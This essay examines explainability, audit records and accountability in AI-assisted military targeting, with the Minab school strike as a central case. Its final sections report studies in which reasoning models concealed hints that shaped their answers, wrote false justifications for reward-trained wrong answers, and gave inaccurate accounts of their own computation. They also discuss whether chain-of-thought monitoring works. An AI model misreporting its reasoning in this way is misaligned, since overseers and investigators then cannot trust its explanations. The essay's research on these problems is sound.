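Kwik and Van Engers's *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) offers a guideline for cases where the readable model is less accurate. It derives the guideline from principles of IHL, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise the risk to civilians. The law sets a minimum for performance and another for explainability, and once a system meets both, performance should take priority. According to the Asser Institute (2024), a research centre in The Hague, a less accurate weapon makes more errors, while a less explainable one makes it harder to hold its users accountable.

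Suppose a state is choosing between three invented systems that nominate buildings as targets:

| System | Wrong nominations per 1,000 | What people can learn about each one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | The score |
| B | 50 | The score, the inputs and the main factors |
| C | 90 | The full calculation |

The state decides that the law allows at most 100 errors per 1,000 and requires at least an account of the main factors. System A fails the second requirement. B and C meet both, so C's greater readability no longer matters, and the state should choose B because it makes 40 fewer errors than C.

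Rudin's stricter rule would allow A, which the lawyers' guideline excludes. Her rule forbids an opaque model only when an interpretable one performs equally well, and C performs worse than A. Her argument against explaining opaque models is more demanding than the rule she proposes.

Under the guideline, the state's choice of system depends mostly on where it sets the minimums. If it accepted good test results in place of an account of the main factors, it would choose A. If it allowed only 40 errors, only A would be accurate enough, but A fails on explainability, so the state could use none of the systems. The guideline is qualitative and does not specify these minimums. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, describes a wider problem: the law's principles are abstract, and many of the people who have to apply them lack legal expertise and struggle to turn them into concrete specifications.

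The error counts also leave out the people who check the nominations. If officers catch a tenth of B's errors, 45 get through. If C's full calculation lets them catch half of C's errors, 45 also get through, and B's greater accuracy is no longer an advantage. A state should therefore compare how well the systems perform with officers checking them, as well as alone.

### Explicit legal rules with learned perception

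A hybrid design might avoid part of the choice. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outline a hypothetical targeting system with two parts. The first, which can use neural networks, interprets the situation, lists possible attacks and predicts their results. The second applies the legal tests as explicit rules. They accept that some of the system's functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may be very difficult to achieve.

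Their proportionality test divides the expected harm to civilians by the expected military advantage, and allows an attack only if

harm ÷ advantage ≤ p

where p is the highest ratio that the designers consider lawful. Suppose p is 0.3. An attack with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.2 and passes. With a harm of 5, the ratio would be 0.5 and the system would reject it.

Another rule, meant to minimise harm, selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. A second attack with a harm of 3 and an advantage of 20 has a ratio of 0.15, so the system selects it over the first attack even though its expected harm to civilians is higher. A lawyer might well object that this isn't what minimising harm means. She can object before anyone builds the system, because she can read the rule. If a neural network had learned to choose the same way from examples, she might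 never have found out.

But the rules depend on values for harm and advantage that come from the learned part of the system. People would grade possible outcomes, and a model would learn to predict their grades. If the model predicts a harm of 2 when the evidence supports 5, the system will approve an attack that the rules would have rejected with the correct number. The designers would check the model statistically, by measuring how accurate its predictions are, so the difficulties of testing remain.

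Kwik and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that this part of the system needs less transparency, because IHL leaves judgements of harm and advantage largely to the commander and sets no rigid standard for them. But that discretion seems to call for more transparency. The law still expects these judgements to be reasonable, and a commander can hardly defend a figure for military advantage if he doesn't know where it came from. Germany's objection to abstract calculations would also apply to a fixed value for p.

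So the opacity largely moves to perception, as it also does in concept bottlenecks. In the version that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes, an ordinary neural network turns the image into concepts, and only the step from concepts to the final class is readable.

The move can still be worthwhile if people can check the learned part's output. The aircraft table uses speed and altitude, which a second radar can confirm. If a hybrid system reports an antenna on the roof and guards at the gate, the officer can look at the photograph and disagree, even if she doesn't know how the network recognised them. She has no comparable way to check a reported military advantage of 10.

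## The view that people and records must answer, not the model

Nobody can court-martial a targeting system or make it compensate a family, even if officers could read every rule in it. On one view, overseers should therefore start with the people and institutions that used the system. They should ask for the audit record, evidence that someone checked the data, and the name of the person who approved the attack before they ask why the model produced its score.

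In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) applies this view to American forces. She argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets is deeply flawed, and that blaming the technology for the school strike at Minab would be a mistake even if AI played a part. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first, in 2015, hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people. The second, in August 2021, killed ten misidentified civilians, seven of them children. In her reading, the operators both times took ambiguous information as proof of a lawful target because they expected to find one. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

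Crootof thinks AI can make bad data and human error more damaging because it lets an operator attack more targets, and that the person who is supposed to catch mistakes may defer to the machine. She proposes redesigning the whole decision process. The Pentagon had started on this in August 2022 with a plan to reduce civilian harm, and later hired about 166 people for the work, but she says it scrapped the effort under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She wrote in April, before much was known about Minab, and later reporting gives her some support. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

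Crootof also identifies a gap in the law. Courts can convict a person of a war crime only if someone acted wilfully, and a state is responsible only for an internationally wrongful act. She considers both standards appropriate, but together they leave civilian victims of accidents without a remedy. She proposes compensating them, which would also give militaries a reason to reduce accidents.

If compensation did not depend on fault, a family would only have to show whose missile it was and whom it killed, without needing to know how a model worked. But a military with a large budget might find it easier to pay than to learn what went wrong, so compensation could not replace an investigation.

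### How an explanation can shift blame

The designers and users of an autonomous system cannot fully predict or control its behaviour, so it can seem unfair to blame any of them for the harm it does. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Many people hope that explanations will close it by helping to trace a decision back to somebody. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations can have the opposite effect.

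Their argument starts from the idea that blame is a response to someone's reasons for acting. If a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may start to treat it as something they can blame, and overlook the company that built it. For example, a spokesperson might announce that "the system nominated the building because of its rooftop antenna", which includes a decision and a reason for it but doesn't mention any officer.

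Lima and colleagues also worry that blame will shift to the people a decision affects, because an explanation can suggest that they had control over it. If officials had told Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist in the "kill list" case, that SKYNET flagged him for his contacts with militants, some people might have thought it was his own fault, even though meeting militants was part of his job.

The evidence for this is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. This shows that people will blame machines, but not that explanations make them more likely to. Lima and colleagues also draw their main examples from medicine, hiring and finance, whereas in an army the chain of command makes it harder to forget who was in charge. Nor does naming a system have to hide the people behind it. The AI Incident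 Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated at Minab, but its entry also names Palantir, Anthropic and US Central Command.

The warning applies best to officials or companies that could gain from a convenient explanation. Lima and colleagues note that designers control what their systems explain and could use this to escape responsibility. They still prefer interpretable models, as Rudin does, and want binding regulation of designers. Crootof's article suggests why regulation might be necessary for military suppliers. The government protects them from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences if a company's model is defective.

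### The strike on the school at Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school at around 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that they were two American cruise missiles, and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. O'Connor's figures are almost the same, but others are higher. EconoTimes notes that a UN communication in July cited information about at least 168 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The mission's count is probably the best figure, because it comes from an investigation and is more recent than most of the others.

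The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains why American records still labelled the school as military after an analyst had doubts in 2019. The analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and commanders never received the note.

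The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains MIDB, had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea more than on Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). Sources told CNN that Central Command used the agency's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

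Officers had later chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder describes an optional step for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency".

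Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, Semafor's sources blamed human error. They thought a fixed site like this would probably have been on a list the military compiled in advance, so nobody needed AI to find it. They also thought AI was unlikely to have made this error, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. In September, people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) lists three causes from the same investigation: outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

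Both accounts could be largely true. People left a false entry in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. Bloomberg's version probably deserves more weight on what Maven did, because its sources took part in the review and spoke six months later, though they are anonymous. It is still unclear how much the recommendation mattered. Maven mainly made the officers faster if they would have attacked every site on the old list anyway, but it contributed to the deaths if they skipped a check because it had recommended the school.

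"AI" could also refer to several different programs here. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites the newspaper's reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that uses Claude.

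The UN mission's conclusion seems harder to reconcile with the others. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission found that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, which makes its conclusion hard to dismiss as partisan.

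But officers could have aimed precisely at the school without knowing it was one, if the database labelled it as military. The dispute is over what they knew or chose to ignore. The Asser Institute argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that it would be hard to claim those responsible had not at least consciously accepted the risk. Crootof, by contrast, discusses the strike mainly as a preventable accident.

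An officer who never saw one of the reported warnings may have been careless, but an officer who dismissed one to save time knew there was a risk. To tell which happened, investigators need a record of who received the warnings and what they did next, rather than a description of how Maven ranks targets.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating, but has published no findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). He also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026), but by late September the military had not officially accepted responsibility. In June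 President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," but he later allowed that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause.

An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and gave the command his findings in April. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that Central Command then let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews, although sharing the interviews more widely might have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual detailed review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

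A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. Cohen's other sources suspected that senior leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason, the detailed review did not exist in July, so an overseer who asked for it then could not have had it.

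Members of Congress kept asking for the findings. On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose them. They wanted an unclassified version for the public, a briefing, and a plan listing specific changes to prevent another such strike. If Iran's figure of more than 175 deaths is correct, the senators wrote, this was the US military's deadliest incident for civilians since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by the 26th. Two days later, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The administration had not released the findings by the time the elections were over.

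### What an explanation could have added

If the reporting is right, a faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation might only have repeated the false database entry. An officer might even have found it reassuring, because she was supposed to look for military facilities.

She would have learned more from the age of the source. The Decoder cites reporting that the imagery was seven years old. Knowing its age requires only a date that stays attached to the data as it passes between systems, not insight into the model. With that date, she would also have known to get a new picture.

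But the alerts CNN described were warnings of this kind, and they did not save the school. Recording a source's age can expose a stale entry only if someone has to act on that information. For example, the software could block a strike until an analyst had checked the site again or a named officer had given a written reason for going ahead. Officers in a hurry might still sign, and one signature could cover hundreds of old entries, but investigators would at least know whom to ask.

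The analyst's note was never in the targeting system, so neither an explanation of Maven's output nor a log of its inputs could have included it. A useful record would have to list the intelligence databases the system had searched and those it had not. An officer who saw that the system had not searched two relevant databases would have had a reason to look in them.

### The USS Vincennes

The recordings from the USS Vincennes show how an audit record can correct mistaken accounts. On the day the cruiser shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told reporters that the plane had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had taped its radar data and the operators' console actions. Investigators found from these tapes that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor and sending a civilian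 transponder signal. Without the tapes, they would have had to rely largely on crew members who sincerely remembered a diving fighter.

Crootof attributes the disaster to automation bias. In her account, Aegis marked the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and the crew trusted the icon over contradictory data, such as the plane's size. But the Navy's investigation traced the mistake to a crew member who misread a transponder signal, which probably came from a military aircraft at the airport. Automation bias also cannot explain the crew's error about altitude, because the system's altitude data were correct.

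The tapes did not show why the crew got it wrong. Investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread the data, but this was an inference from interviews and psychology. Human decisions can be opaque, like a model's, but investigators could question the officers under oath, compare their answers with the tapes and recommend changes to training.

Despite the good records, the Navy disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. This is close to what Crootof proposes for accidents, although the families waited almost eight years for it.

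### A death in Iraq

Investigators had less information after the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The military looked into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and eventually accepted that it had killed a civilian. In January 2025 it sent his family a letter of condolence that did not mention the circumstances. His brother told Airwars that the family had received no payment from the American military.

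The military is confused about whether AI was involved, probably for the mundane reason that investigators didn't check. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they mainly covered whether a strike harmed civilians. None examined the technology that helped to select the target. A spokesperson is unlikely to be able to find out two years later if the inquiry didn't cover it.

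This would be easy to fix. By 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used AI so often that it had created a standard label to disclose which intelligence products were made with AI. If that label stayed with a product when analysts copied it into a target folder, investigators could check within minutes whether AI was involved.

Whether the strike was AI-assisted may not be the most important question about al-Rawi's death. The missile hit a parked car, and his family said he was standing a few metres away. If Maven identified the car correctly, an explanation of the detection would not help explain why he died. His family would need to know whether anyone had looked for bystanders and who had approved the strike. Labelling strikes as AI-assisted matters more across many cases, because without the labels nobody can work out whether those strikes kill more civilians than others do.

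### What a log leaves out

The main objection to relying on records is that a log shows what happened but not why an opaque model scored one site higher than another. Suppose the system scores the two-storey building 0.87 and a similar building nearby 0.62. The photographs of both are a day old, the same analyst reviewed them, and nobody dismissed a warning. The army attacks the first building, which turns out to be a clinic. The log is complete and everyone followed the procedure, but investigators still don't know what raised the clinic's score, so they can't tell whether the system will nominate another clinic.

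They may then blame whoever's name is on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An analyst who could not have seen the fault would be taking responsibility for decisions by the engineers who built the model and the officials who bought it. Lima and colleagues mention a proposal for automated warfare that would partly avoid this by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility for the system's actions. That person should also have the power to slow down the operation or refuse the software, because otherwise accepting responsibility would change little.

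Defenders of records can reply that good records make explanations possible. If the military has kept the model and the images, engineers can repeat the antenna test on the stored case. If it has kept neither, they cannot apply even the best explanation method. This is a strong reason to demand records first, though it does not make explanations unnecessary. An ordinary log is not enough, because suppliers update their models and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers may get a different answer unless they have saved the exact version, the settings and the original output.

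How much this matters depends on what the model contributed. If Maven recommended the school because of a label people had put in the database, the label's history explains most of what went wrong. If a neural network had picked the school from photographs alone, there would be no label to trace, and investigators would need to know what in the photographs had misled it.

### What an audit record must contain

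These cases suggest what a military should store for each target:

| Entry | What it lets an overseer find out | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each piece of data, its date and the last check | Whether the information was still true | Minab, where the label and imagery were years old |
| Databases searched, and relevant ones left out | What the system never received | Minab, where the 2019 note was in another tool |
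| AI tools used, with versions and settings | Whether AI contributed, and how to run the case again | The strike that killed al-Rawi |
| Scores, rankings and recommendations | What the software proposed | Minab, where Maven's role is still disputed |
| Data on the operators' screens, and their actions | Whether people reported correctly what they saw | The Vincennes |
| Warnings, who dismissed them and why | Whether an officer made a mistake or accepted a risk | Minab |
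| The person who approved the attack, and the legal reasons | Who has to justify it | All three cases |

The Senate's bills would require some of these entries, but none lists them all. Software can save most of them automatically, and storage would cost very little compared with a cruise missile, at roughly $2 million. Writing the reasons takes people's time, but under doctrine, analysts should already explain why they nominate a target, so much of this work should happen anyway.

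Securing access to records is harder than storing them. At Minab, Central Command ran the campaign, received the findings about its own strike and then restricted who could see the interviews. It could have restricted a perfect audit record in the same way. Crootof's approach has a similar weakness, because it depends on a commitment to careful targeting that she thinks the Pentagon has abandoned. The risk that a command will restrict access is a reason to send a copy of each record automatically to someone outside the chain of command, such as the inspector general. A command could withhold a model's explanations just as easily, so the risk is no reason to prefer them.

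Outsiders can replace only part of a withheld record. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group spent months going through open sources and published the names and ages of the people killed at Minab. That gives the public a death toll it can check. But open-source research is unlikely to reveal which officer dismissed a warning on a classified system.

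## Whether after-the-fact explanations are true to the model

If a military has kept the model and its inputs, an investigator can apply an explanation method to a target nomination years later. She will almost certainly get an explanation, because most of these methods produce one for any model and any input, but it may not reflect how the model produced the nomination. Researchers have tested for this repeatedly since 2018, and several popular methods did badly. Re-running the model with changed inputs can answer some narrow questions.

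### How the main methods work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses gradients. For each pixel x, software calculates ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score S changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter, and colours the pixels where this rate is largest. In a photograph of the two-storey building, it might colour the rooftop antenna.

Gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes to the image. A model may respond so strongly to the antenna that making it slightly fainter doesn't change the output, although removing it would. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline such as a black image, brightening it step by step into the real photograph and adding up the gradients along the way. GradCAM produces a coarser map from one of the network's later layers, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns.

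Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution. Many tools use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and all the others have baseline values. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in output when i joins the set, and the left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, software adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. This takes too long with many features, so the popular tool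 SHAP approximates it.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The antenna test gives one: if the antenna is removed, the system no longer nominates the building. The tester runs the actual model, so the result is true of the altered picture. But if he covers the antenna with a grey square, the score may fall because the model has never encountered a building with a grey square on its roof. Madsen and colleagues call this a failure of validity. Their definition of faithfulness also requires agreement, meaning that an explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input. Gradient maps can fail that condition because a gradient covers only small changes, and people usually care about bigger ones.

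If someone asks a language model for its reasons after it has answered, the model generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, just as it generates any other text. Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it need not include everything that influenced the answer.

### Three models with the same explanation

Suppose three simple models each use two signals, an antenna on the roof and an intercepted radio call from inside the building. Model A outputs 1 only if both are present. Model B adds 0.5 for each signal present. Model C outputs 1 if either is present. In this example both signals are present, and the baseline is the case where neither is.

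| Model | Output with both signals | Output with one signal | Output with neither | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Software can add the two signals in only two orders. In Model A, the first signal contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Each signal comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. In Model B, each signal contributes 0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 0.5. In Model C, the first signal contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, so the average is again 0.5.

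An investigator then discovers that the radio call came from a different building. Without the call, Model A's output drops to 0, so the system would not have nominated the building. Model B's output drops to 0.5, and whether the system would still have nominated the building depends on its threshold. Model C's output stays at 1. The analyst's error in locating the call therefore determined the nomination with Model A but had no effect with Model C, yet the explanation is 0.5 and 0.5 for all three models.

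The Shapley values are calculated correctly, but each is an average over many hypothetical cases, and the investigator needs to know about one of them. She can find out by deleting the call and running the model again. If she tests only one signal at a time, however, she may conclude that neither signal in Model C mattered, because deleting either one alone doesn't change the output. She also has to try deleting both, and with 20 signals there are more than a million combinations to test.

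### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map that highlights an antenna might look just as convincing if the model had learned nothing. In one of two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random, as did maps that combined it with GradCAM.

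In the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, people could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the map's pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as randomisation began. An analyst who only looked at the map could have missed this problem, which a statistical comparison would have exposed.

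In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Integrated Gradients maps of a handwritten zero still showed the shape of the zero. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. An officer looking at a map that outlines a building and its antenna may therefore learn only that the photograph contains a building with an antenna.

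Later work softened some of these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the tasks to remove possible confounding factors, using pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. The paper kept the principle that nobody should explain a model with a map that doesn't depend on it, but acknowledged that researchers generally don't know what the correct map is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the two tests to models that locate objects in a picture, which is closer to what Maven does with satellite images and video. Passing the tests is a low standard, since a map can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

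### Methods that contradict each other

An investigator who uses several explanation methods, planning to trust whatever they agree on, may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods across eight models and four datasets, which covered criminal risk, credit, news articles and photographs.

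Agreement between methods varied widely. On photographs divided into larger regions, LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case, and a version of SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. On individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was 0.001. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

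Explanation methods can disagree without being wrong, because they calculate different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats each method as a mathematical object with its own baseline and rules. For example, a gradient for a tiny change and a Shapley value for a comparison with an empty image can both be correct. An investigator should therefore choose the method that fits her question before she sees any results. Otherwise, a command with six explanations could publish whichever one highlights the antenna. People can also deliberately construct misleading explanations.

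*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of software that detects floods in satellite radar images, treats strong disagreement between explanation methods as a warning, but notes that methods can agree and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. Such training would spare officers some confusion, but would not in itself make the explanations faithful to the model.

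Explanations can also differ between models that give the same answer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models across 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction, their three most important features differed by at least one 76.8% of the time, and they had none of the three in common 8% of the time. This is another reason to archive the exact model that nominated a building. If the contractor has deleted it and supplies a newer version that gives the same score, the explanation may concern quite different features.

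### What feature scores cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of the problem with Models A, B and C. Their proof covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Second, if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's own effect.

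Imagine that an investigator sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model reacts to small changes in the antenna or ignores them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately flexible models such as most neural networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is her worst-case chance of detecting a reaction that exists, and specificity is her worst-case chance of correctly reporting that there is none. If she wants to be sure of detecting at least 80% of real reactions, she can be sure of clearing no more than 20% of the models that ignore the antenna, which is no better than guessing. The scores fail because they also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be nothing like the building.

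This is a worst-case result, so the scores can still be right in some cases. For linear models, most methods give the right answer. To find out what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The researchers recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. An investigator who deletes the radio call and runs the model again is doing this on a small scale.

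More recent work has looked for ways around the theorem and found new limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. In the example, a method that scores groups could assign all of Model A's output to the pair of signals and half of Model B's output to each signal, which would reveal the difference between the models.

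*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that usually occur together, such as an antenna and a satellite dish. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, as Rudin's Rashomon sets would suggest. The paper proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete (ranking every feature) all at once. As a partial remedy, it proposes averaging the scores over many models and not ranking the antenna against the dish. This could help a weapons reviewer who wants to know what the training data support. It is much less useful to an investigator, who needs to explain the one model that nominated the building.

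The measures of faithfulness are themselves in dispute. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful. If a law required "faithful" explanations without naming a measure, whoever wrote the compliance report would choose it.

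### A language model's stated reasons

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or metadata containing the answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

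The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. Training on harder problems at first made Claude's reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

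Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are contrived, and that the questions were easy enough for models to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary benchmark questions without hints. It still found unfaithful reasoning, for example when a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

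Newer measurements are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Researchers who later repeated the hint test found DeepSeek R1 far more faithful than Anthropic had reported. Scoring can explain part of such a gap, because another AI model usually judges whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint, and a stricter judge produces a lower score. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that it also varies with where and how the model receives the cue. A single faithfulness percentage for a model is therefore of little use to an inquiry, which would need a figure for the kind of task and input at issue.

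*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues that safety work may not require complete faithfulness. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for long or complicated problems. If a model can't solve a problem without the scratchpad, the important steps are likely to appear there. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) similarly argues that people may be able to spot misbehaviour in a chain of thought that doesn't fully account for the model's reasoning, and that faithfulness and monitorability each need their own evidence.

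METR's argument is persuasive for a task such as comparing 40 intelligence reports to work out who commands a militia. It is weaker for an influence that takes no effort to use, such as a label the model can copy without a scratchpad.

A model's after-the-fact explanation can be wrong even when the model is not being deceptive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to describe addition separately,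 and that it learned to describe addition by imitating the many human explanations in its training data.

### When chat models feed targeting software

These findings matter more now that Maven has reportedly used language models such as Claude and Grok. An officer who works with a chat model can ask why a building is on the list and will get a fluent paragraph in reply.

The line of metadata in Anthropic's experiment resembles an entry in a target database. Suppose a database wrongly labels a school as part of a naval base, and a language model receives this label along with satellite images. The model might nominate the building because of the label, but write that the perimeter wall, the vehicles and the nearby pier indicate military use. If all three are in the images, the officer would confirm them and have no reason to check the label. An investigator who later trusted the model's explanation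 would look for a fault in the image analysis and leave the false label in the database.

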